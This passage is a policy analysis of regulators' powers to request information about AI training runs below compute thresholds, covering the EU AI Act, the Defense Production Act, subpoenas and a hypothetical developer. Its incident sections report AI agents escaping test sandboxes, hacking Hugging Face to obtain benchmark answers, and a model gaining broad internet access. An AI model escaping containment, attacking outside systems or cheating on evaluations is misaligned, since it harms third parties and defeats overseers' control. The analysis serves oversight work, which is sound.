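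A regulator can also send the same questions to every company it knows to be training large models. This makes unusual answers easier to spot, but it takes up many companies' time. The regulator can instead ask a third party, such as Halden's cloud provider, how many chip-hours Halden used in April. The provider has less reason to lie than Halden does, but it knows much less about the work. The strongest power is to order Halden to submit the model for testing, because officials then no longer depend on Halden's description of what the model can do. However, testing requires skilled testers, whom a new regulator may not have.

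### The EU's powers, article by article

The AI Act spreads these powers over several articles, most of which apply to models below its 10^25 threshold.

| Article | Power | Use below 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel alerts the AI Office to a risky model | Yes |
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and information from a provider | Yes |
| 51 and 52 | The Commission designates a model as having systemic risk | Yes |
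| 92 | The AI Office tests a model | To check compliance; to investigate systemic risk only after designation |
| 101 | The Commission fines a provider | Yes |

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the technical documents the Act requires, or for anything else it needs to assess the provider's compliance. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission can therefore ask about models trained with as little as a hundredth of the compute that triggers the notice requirement. That includes Halden's distilled model, which took 10^24 operations to train, if Halden sells it in Europe.

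The required documents already include training compute. For an open-source model that is exempt from the documentation requirement, the Commission would have to request the figure separately and show why it needed it.

The Commission can request information only to check compliance with the Act. It can ask whether small updates have taken a model past 10^25 operations, because a provider that crossed the threshold without giving notice has broken the law. It probably can't use this power for a general study of small-scale training in Europe. However, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work, which leaves some room for scientific questions.

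The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its facts and reasons, and the Commission may then use its other powers to investigate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Tips can also come from companies that build products on someone else's model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel for these companies to use when they suspect that the model's provider has broken the rules. A separate tool lets insiders report anonymously and answer the AI Office's questions without revealing who they are. This anonymity could be especially useful for episodic training, because outsiders may never notice a small update. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not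 cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

The Commission can designate a model after an alert or on its own initiative. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore consider designating a small model because of its popularity as well as its abilities. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

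Designation also makes testing easier. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model if the answers to an Article 91 request were not enough to judge compliance. It can test a model for systemic risk only if the model is already classified as posing such risk. The Commission would probably have to request information about Halden's distilled model and then designate it before testing how well it breaks into networks. The AI Office can use outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model.

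The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A provider can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer, even if its model breaks no other rule. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

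### Limits on the Commission's questions

An Article 91 request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act does not set a minimum or maximum length for the deadline. The AI Office may first talk to the provider in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

The EU's Court of Justice has enforced the duty to state a purpose. In 2016 it annulled a long questionnaire that the Commission had sent to the cement company HeidelbergCement in a competition investigation, because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. The AI Act is a different law, but a letter to Halden whose only stated purpose was "we are concerned about AI safety" would be open to the same challenge. In an earlier competition case, *Orkem* (1989), the Court held that companies must answer factual questions but do not have to admit an infringement.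 A question about the number of operations is factual, so companies should rarely be able to refuse to answer it on that ground.

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

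A more important limit is that Article 91 covers only the provider of the model, so it does not let the Commission question Halden's cloud provider. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected breach. A similar provision for cloud firms in the AI Act would make unreported training much easier to find.

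### The first requests under the EU Act

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the Commission added 38 people to the AI Office to enforce them, and that regulators can interview employees during investigations.

The first round of questions went to the largest AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission asked how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. On 6 November the AI Office sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta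 a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Uuk writes that the office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. That is 18 days after the second round, which is quick for an EU investigation.

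Accounts differ on when the Commission began asking about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says it began in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, also links requests disclosed in October to the hacks, and adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's account is the most direct, but the hacks could easily have prompted the earlier questions about testing and monitoring too.

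Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson for the Commission said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These requests show that the Commission can get answers from two large, cooperative companies, but they are weaker evidence that it could find something nobody had told it about. According to the Financial Express article, both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some other cases from the press. A request also cannot produce records that a company never kept, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

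The published accounts of the questions do not mention training compute. Uuk reports that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about training compute.

### Compulsory surveys in the United States

The widest federal power to ask about small training runs comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", according to the Federal Register notice for the 2024 proposal. It also authorizes inspecting records and premises and taking sworn testimony. The President has delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

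Section 705 has no compute threshold and does not require the recipient to have filed anything first. BIS could therefore ask Halden about its distilled model, or ask the cloud provider for Halden's chip-hours. The follow-up questions in the 2024 proposal were much narrower, although they came from the same statute. President Trump's revocation of the Biden order did not affect section 705.

BIS used this power for its January 2024 survey of AI developers. The approach has a practical weakness, since BIS would not have sent the survey to a company it had never heard of.

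The information also has to serve the purposes of the Act, which concern industry's ability to support national defence. In its 2024 notice, BIS argued that military suppliers would need reliable AI models, and that the government had to know which models an enemy could use to build weapons or find software flaws. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, so questions about a model's hacking abilities are easy to justify, but it would be much harder to justify asking whether a small model discriminates against job applicants. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

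Companies can ask BIS to keep their answers confidential, and section 705(d) then forbids disclosure unless withholding the information would harm national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine would buy about 3,300 chip-hours at the rate used for Halden's distilled model, so prison is probably the stronger incentive to answer.

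The 2018 renewal of Section 705 ran until 30 September 2025, and any survey after that date depends on a later extension by Congress.

### Clearance for identical questions

A federal agency that wants to ask ten or more persons the same questions within a year must follow the Paperwork Reduction Act. Normally the agency publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the questions to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which has up to 60 more days to decide. If the agency skips this process, it cannot penalise anyone for refusing to answer.

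Clearance could take longer than the training. Each of Halden's updates takes about a month, so it might finish one and start preparing the next before BIS could send its first question. BIS can request emergency clearance, which lasts at most 180 days.

Sending only nine letters does not always avoid the clearance requirement. The government's regulations presume that questions addressed to all or most of an industry involve ten or more persons, even if the industry has fewer than ten companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted between five and ten American companies at the frontier, so a survey of all of them would probably need clearance. An investigation of Halden alone would not, because the law exempts investigations of specific companies, though generally not of whole industries.

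BIS can therefore question one suspicious developer quickly, but needs months to learn whether that developer is unusual. An agency could avoid much of the delay by getting a standard questionnaire cleared in advance, but the questions would have to still make sense for training methods a year or two later.

### The legal test for subpoenas

US courts usually judge an agency's subpoena, a legal order to provide documents or testimony, by a test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). In that case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had told salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order, and the Supreme Court upheld the demand. It held that the agency must have authority for the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The agency does not have to show that anyone has probably broken the law, and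 can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody has.

In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Labor Secretary had subpoenaed a shoe manufacturer's payroll records to find out whether a wage law covered some of its factories. The company wanted a court to decide whether the law applied before it handed over the records, and the Supreme Court refused. By the same logic, a developer could not withhold its compute total on the ground that the total is below a threshold of 10^26 operations and the law therefore does not apply, because the agency needs the total to decide whether the law applies.

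The FTC still has the power it used on the salt producers. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to file special reports, even if it does not suspect a particular violation. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud firms. The FTC could probably ask about training compute in a study of competition. It would have more trouble justifying a study of hacking risks, because its mandate is consumer protection and competition.

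### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can usually demand documents and answers while investigating a suspected violation of state law. California's general investigation statute covers records and written answers, and California courts apply a test much like the one in *Morton Salt*. Because the state's attorney general also enforces SB 53, the office could subpoena a developer for each model's running compute total. This would partly make up for SB 53's regular reports, which don't include a compute figure.

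Elsewhere, attorneys general would more often have to rely on consumer protection law. They would have plausible grounds for a request if a company advertised a model as safe while hiding dangerous test results. Small, undisclosed training runs would not be deceptive by themselves, and a state without a law like SB 53 would struggle to explain why they were relevant.

The Paperwork Reduction Act does not apply to states, which can also question third parties, including cloud firms. Federal privacy law lets state and federal officials subpoena a cloud customer's name, session times, types of service and payment details. The customer's files have much stronger protection, but officials do not need them to estimate chip-hours because billing records are enough.

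If a company refuses a state subpoena, the attorney general may have to go to court to enforce it. Judges can also block demands that officials make in bad faith. The Texas attorney general demanded records from the media watchdog Media Matters, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order against him because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company that had publicly criticised an attorney general might try the same defence.

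### Requests under the FRONTIER Act bill

The FRONTIER Act bill relies on outside auditors and assessors. Its sections on reporting and verification let officials see the work of these firms, but they do not create a general power to question a developer about a smaller model. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives officials three kinds of access:

- A large frontier developer must show the Under Secretary and the Attorney General its yearly audit report on request, with permitted redactions.
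- A very large frontier developer and its assessor must provide the full assessment report and the supporting materials on request.
- The Under Secretary can require an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

All three depend on the developer having trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

Officials might still learn about a covered developer's smaller models indirectly. Suppose Halden were in the very large tier because of its January model and its finances. Its assessor would be entitled to all the information "reasonably necessary" to judge its safety framework, which must apply to every frontier model. To check that Halden had not left out a frontier model, the assessor could reasonably ask how close the older model's training compute was to 10^26. The Under Secretary could then request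 the assessor's working papers. This would be slow, and Halden could dispute whether the assessor needed the figure.

A developer that refuses an extra assessment risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill's list of violations that carry this penalty omits failure to hand over the full assessment and its supporting materials, perhaps by accident, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply. The assessment materials would be exempt from freedom of information requests, which should make developers more willing to share them.

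The Under Secretary could also use regulations to add questions to the post-assessment reports of very large developers, and to the reports that any frontier developer files after an incident. A question about the compute used for models below the threshold would fit naturally in the post-assessment reports. However, this would create a regular reporting requirement, and it would not provide information about a company that had no frontier model.

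### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found an unknown flaw in an internal server and used it to get online. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took information that would help them cheat on the benchmark. ECO reports that there were more than 700 agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it before OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

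OpenAI identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and described another as more capable and not yet released. Diario TI says this second model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The amount of compute used for either model is not public, which weakens McCandlish's argument that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the incident outside regulation. IT之家 reports that he gave no figure for OpenAI's models and acknowledged that Anthropic does not have other developers' training data. Anthropic's own figures make his explanation plausible, but it is still a guess about a competitor.

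*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But "threshold" could refer to harm as well as compute. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The theft of benchmark answers falls far short of both. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI could have argued that the incident showed no such increase in risk and that it took place in such an evaluation.

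So even a lower California threshold of 10^25 might not have covered this incident. McCandlish's argument would be much stronger if the state had said the models were too small.

The proposed FRONTIER Act treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no injury, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. If both models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under the bill.

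The EU Act more likely covered the incident. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. The presence of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the first part, because OpenAI had already released it. The EU's lower compute threshold also makes the Act more likely to have covered the model.

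Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the unreleased prototype, as Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

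The Commission could help settle whether the Act already covered OpenAI's prototype by asking which model, if any, it came from and how many operations each stage of training took. The Commission's guidelines treat later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so if OpenAI made the prototype by further training a released model, the Commission would have a good argument that the Act already covered it. If OpenAI pretrained the prototype from scratch, the research exemption would be harder to overcome.

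Other regulators could have asked for the same figures, with different obstacles.

| Regulator and power | Could it have asked for both models' compute? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 91 | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol; probably for the prototype | The research exemption |
| Commerce Department, section 705 | Yes, if the power was in force | A link to national defence |
| California's attorney general, subpoena | Yes, to check whether SB 53 applied | A possible court challenge |
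| Under Secretary, FRONTIER Act bill | Probably, through an extra assessment, if OpenAI had another model above 10^26 | The assessor's need for the figures |

Commerce and California could also have asked Hugging Face for its records of the attack. The Commission could not have done so under Article 91, because Hugging Face was not the provider of the models that attacked it. Hugging Face cooperated with OpenAI and published its findings, so the gap probably made little difference in this case, but a victim that wanted to avoid bad publicity might have kept quiet.

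Virkkunen says several US states are investigating. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This description closely fits the Hugging Face incident and does not depend on anyone being injured. But the proposal refers to "frontier models", so unless California also changes that definition, the new duty would still not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

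## Choosing which smaller or episodic runs to ask about

A regulator with the power to ask about training runs below the threshold needs a way to pick one out of hundreds, and every kind of evidence it could use will also lead it to harmless runs.

### Grounds for a request

One reason to ask about a run is that the model performs much better than its declared compute would suggest. Epoch AI combines capability scores with compute data to estimate how much progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better software. A regulator could use a similar analysis to predict a model's score from its declared compute. If models declared at 10^24 operations usually score between 120 and 135 on some index and a new one scores 150, its developer may have left some compute out of the count.

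Or the developer may simply be good at training models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The regulator would have to test models with the same amount of thinking time, and even then it would often pick out developers with better methods. Their filings would be accurate, but a regulator would probably still want to know about a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of twenty.

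A safety incident is more concrete. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so officials there should learn of some incidents without looking for them. But incidents have become common. In November the California governor's office referred to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

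Many incidents also have more to do with how a company set up a test than with how it trained the model. OpenAI had lowered its models' guardrails before they broke into Hugging Face. In one of Anthropic's tests, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos to try to escape from an isolated computer. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* recounts that the model succeeded and then went further, finding a way to get broad internet access. An incident is a good reason to ask which model caused it and how the developer trained that model, but it is not evidence of an unreported run.

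A whistleblower's report is another reason to ask about a run. SB 53 protects AI whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The governor's advisers now want to include contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even with better protection, whistleblower reports will be least useful for small projects, because smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*.

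A tip may come from someone with a grudge, or from someone who saw part of a project and mistook a routine experiment for a major run. Acting on the tip can also expose the source. If only four engineers knew about a run in June, a company that receives a letter about it will know that one of them talked.

Cloud firms' records may also contradict a filing. If a developer reports 10^25 operations in a quarter and its invoices show enough chip-hours for five times that, the regulator can reasonably ask about the rest. Often the developer will have used the remaining chip-hours to serve customers or run experiments. The records also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI traced to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include chips in China and chips belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners.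 Small developers probably own a disproportionate share of these, which makes small runs harder for a regulator to find.

Repeated runs just under the threshold are also worth asking about, especially if each run starts from the weights the previous one produced. But a developer may legally choose a smaller run to avoid the duties of a larger one, and a company that rents the same chips for the same period every few months will have runs of similar size. Similar compute totals for unrelated models are therefore weak evidence.

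The last reason to ask about a smaller run is that it is in a sensitive field, such as biology, for which the revoked 2023 Biden order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations. At the rates used earlier for Halden's distilled model, a run of that size costs about $210,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Asking every developer above that threshold would mean writing to many scientists who study proteins or design drugs. A short survey of the whole field, with an end date like those on the Treasury's targeting orders, would be fairer than treating each laboratory as a suspect.

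### How many requests would be useful

Suppose developers carry out 400 runs a year below the disclosure threshold, and 8 of them matter, perhaps because they gave a model a dangerous ability. The regulator has a signal, built from some of the grounds above, that flags 6 of the 8 and also 5% of the other 392, or about 20. The regulator then sends about 26 requests, of which 6 are useful.

That is less than a quarter because harmless runs outnumber the others 49 to 1, even though the signal flags only 5% of the harmless ones. The alternatives do much worse by this measure.

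| Method | Requests or filings | Runs that matter | Share that is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when the signal flags a run | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Ask about every run | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Lower the threshold | 120 | 4 | 3% |
| Ask about 26 runs at random | 26 | 0.5 on average | 2% |

The third row assumes that 120 of the 400 runs would exceed the lower threshold, including 4 of the 8 that matter.

Asking about every run covers all 8, but officials still have to recognise them among 400 answers. Officials who review banks' suspicious activity reports face the same problem on a far larger scale.

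A lower threshold has advantages that the table leaves out. Developers can file before training starts, officials have no discretion over who files, and filing doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion. But Koopmanschap and Barten, who study international agreements, warn that enforcement becomes more expensive as a threshold falls, because more actors can break the rules.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A sample of 26 has only a 42% chance of including any of the 8 runs. Random sampling is much better at finding common problems. If one developer in ten makes a serious counting error, a random sample of 30 developers has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Random requests can also protect whistleblowers, because a company that receives a letter cannot be sure that anyone reported it. A regulator could send ten random requests a year to find common problems and protect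 whistleblowers, without expecting to discover a dangerous model.

These results depend on invented rates, and the false alarm rate matters a great deal. If the signal flagged 10% of harmless runs instead of 5%, the regulator would send 45 requests to find the same 6 runs. The example also assumes that the regulator has some record of all 400 runs. If it knew about only half of them, and the runs that matter were no easier to notice than the others, it would find about 3 instead of 6.

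Combining signals can help. With two independent signals of this quality, a regulator that asked only when both flagged a run would make about 5 or 6 requests, nearly all of them useful, but would miss almost half of the runs that matter. If it asked when either signal flagged a run, it would make about 46 requests and find 7 or 8 of the runs that matter. But real signals are unlikely to be independent. For example, a more efficient training method could raise a model's score and also keep the developer's runs below the threshold, so both signals would flag a run for the same innocent reason.

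### Asking in stages

Most of the 26 developers have done nothing of interest, so the regulator should begin with questions they can answer quickly. The hours in this table are invented.

| Stage | What the regulator asks for | Developer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmation that a training run happened, and which model it changed | 2 hours |
| 2 | Dates, type and number of chips, duration, utilisation and parent model | 20 hours |
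| 3 | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | 200 hours |

The parent model is the one whose weights the run started from. For a distilled model, the regulator should also ask for the teacher.

If every developer had to answer everything at once, the 26 requests would take 5,772 hours. If all 26 instead complete the first two stages and the answers justify sending 8 on to the third, the total falls to 2,172 hours. With staging, however, officials may stop too early. One of the 6 developers whose runs matter might send records that look routine, and the regulator would then never see its test results.

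At the second stage, the regulator should ask for records as well as a total. For example, an invented company called Tarn has never filed a regular report. It trains one model in four bursts over a year, using chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The rule sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for cumulative training compute.

| Burst | Chips | Hours | Operations at 40% utilisation |
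|---|---|---|---|
| January, pretraining | 2,400 | 900 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| April, more pretraining | 2,400 | 700 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| July, reinforcement learning | 3,000 | 600 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| October, reinforcement learning | 3,000 | 500 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | | | 1.03 × 10^25 |

In November, outside testers find that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The regulator asks Tarn whether it has trained the model since January, and Tarn confirms four runs. It adds that the runs totaled 7.9 × 10^24 operations, so it did not have to report them.

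The regulator then asks for the records, which show that each run started from the model the previous run produced, so all four belong to one model. The chip-hours give a total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Tarn's figure was lower because half of the July and October runs went to generating attempts at tasks, and Tarn counted only the half spent training on those attempts. The European Commission's guidelines would probably count both halves. The regulator could not have found this difference or applied its own counting rules from Tarn's total alone.

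The recount does not settle whether Tarn crossed the threshold, because the total is so close to it. At 35% utilisation instead of 40%, the total would be 9 × 10^24. The regulator would need to see the measurements behind Tarn's utilisation figure before accusing it of failing to report.

The regulator can move to the third stage without resolving that dispute, since the model's hacking ability and training history already justify asking for test results. If Tarn saved a copy of the weights after each burst, it could test all four copies to find out when the ability appeared. The regulator could also require Tarn to report the running total after every further burst for the next year, so that it would learn of a fifth burst without someone first having to become suspicious again.

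If Tarn's records had shown a single run of 3 × 10^24 operations and the testers had made a mistake, the regulator would have closed the file after 22 hours of Tarn's time.

### Burden, secrecy and delay

Tarn spent about $21 million on training, so 22 hours of paperwork is a trivial burden. The burden is larger for a five-person laboratory, where 200 hours of testing would take one person away from other work for more than a month. Heim and Koessler expect cheaper compute and better algorithms to bring more of these less wealthy developers above any fixed threshold. The same trends will make smaller runs more worth asking about.

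The regulator can limit this burden by giving small developers longer deadlines and by running the third-stage tests itself. Some burden would remain, because developers can't answer the second-stage questions if they kept no records. The law would therefore have to require everyone above some low level of compute to record the dates, chip-hours and parent model of each run. Cloud invoices already contain most of this information for developers that rent their chips, so the extra work should be small, but it would apply to all 400 runs, not just the 26.

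Trade secrets are a more serious concern for larger companies. In the second stage, the regulator does not ask for code or training data, but a competitor could still learn a lot about a company's plans from the length of each run and the choice of parent model. Staging the requests helps because the regulator collects the most sensitive material from the fewest developers. Officials could also inspect detailed logs at the developer's office and take away only their calculations. But safeguards cannot undo a leak, so a regulator should collect only the records it plans to use.

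The objection about delay is harder to answer. The regulator questioned Tarn in November, ten months after the first burst. Cloud records might have led it to ask in April, when Tarn returned to the same model, but nothing distinguished the January run from hundreds of others. If a single short run produces a dangerous model, a regulator that waits until it is suspicious will usually be too late. Faster incident reporting would help a little, but it begins only after something has gone wrong. California's advisers want to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters.

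This objection has become stronger since Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models used. The next day, backslashN worried that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, or might already be. Quarterly reports of running totals would give earlier warning than requests. Requests are better suited to checking those reports and finding developers that should have filed them but didn't.

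### The federal orders of June 2026

Officials could also use requests to harass a company they dislike. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 is evidence about this risk, although it involved product restrictions rather than information requests. An abusive information request would do much less damage than restricting a company's products.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so the order led to a global shutdown of both models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare.

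The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described only a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Amazon researchers had discovered this workaround. Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same results, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's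 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that because of this history, and because officials had no agreed threshold for a dangerous model, it was hard to tell whether they were acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company they disliked. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law in Singling Out Anthropic's Latest Models* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the order for focusing on one company.

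Soon afterwards, however, the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS. So hostility to Anthropic is probably not the whole explanation. But harsh treatment of two companies doesn't show that the administration was following a standard, and Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the resulting approval system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

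The legal basis was also doubtful. Customers use these models remotely, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access. Commerce could in theory have put the models on its list of controlled items, but that is unlikely, according to a Harvard Law Review essay, because the department had withdrawn the rule that would have created the relevant category. The Center for American Progress points out that only ten days before the order, the President had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models.

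This matters for information requests because Commerce would also send those, under the Defense Production Act, another old law applied to a new purpose. Commerce needed only a broad power and a plausible national security concern to act within three days of a release. Nothing it did in June suggests that it would be more careful with a power that attracts less attention.

### Testing the safeguards

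Written criteria would make each request easier to challenge. The regulator would publish its grounds for requesting information and how strong the evidence must be for each, and every request would have to name its ground and summarise the facts. In June, such a rule might have made Commerce explain what Fable 5 could do that other public models could not. On Anthropic's account, Commerce would have had no good answer. An official who wants to question a company can still often find a ground that fits. Publishing exact numerical cut-offs would also help developers avoid them, so it would be better to disclose those only to a court or an independent inspector.

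A cap on the total number of requests would work badly. A cap of 30 a year leaves room for the 26 in the example, but in a year with dozens of escapes from test environments, the regulator would use up all 30 on incidents and have none left for other grounds. A cap also would not have helped in June, when one order was enough. Limiting how often the regulator can question the same company is more useful. For example, the regulator might need new evidence before sending a company a third request within twelve months. A separate limit on third-stage demands would protect developers from the questions that are most expensive to answer without stopping the regulator from asking simple ones.

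Appeals need to be fast, because a developer can finish another burst of training while an appeal is pending. California's advisers face a harder version of this problem in their proposed emergency shutdowns. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and investigate after each order to learn from it.

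An information request needs less force than that. The regulator could require a developer to answer the first two stages during an appeal, with the answers sealed until a judge rules. The third stage would wait unless the regulator shows that the matter is urgent. In June, Anthropic spent 18 days negotiating with the department that had issued the order. A prompt hearing before someone outside that department would have been a better test of the government's reasons.

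Published statistics would let outsiders judge the system as a whole. Each year the regulator could state how many requests it sent on each ground, how many reached each stage, how many were useful and how many went to the company it questioned most. If only 1 request in 50 on some ground proved useful, the regulator would have to improve that ground or drop it.

Statistics would reveal political misuse only slowly. If the regulator divided 26 requests among ten companies at random, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that some company would receive at least 6, so a company that received 6 could not prove much from the count alone. An inspector who can read the letters and compare them with the written criteria would notice a weak pretext much sooner.
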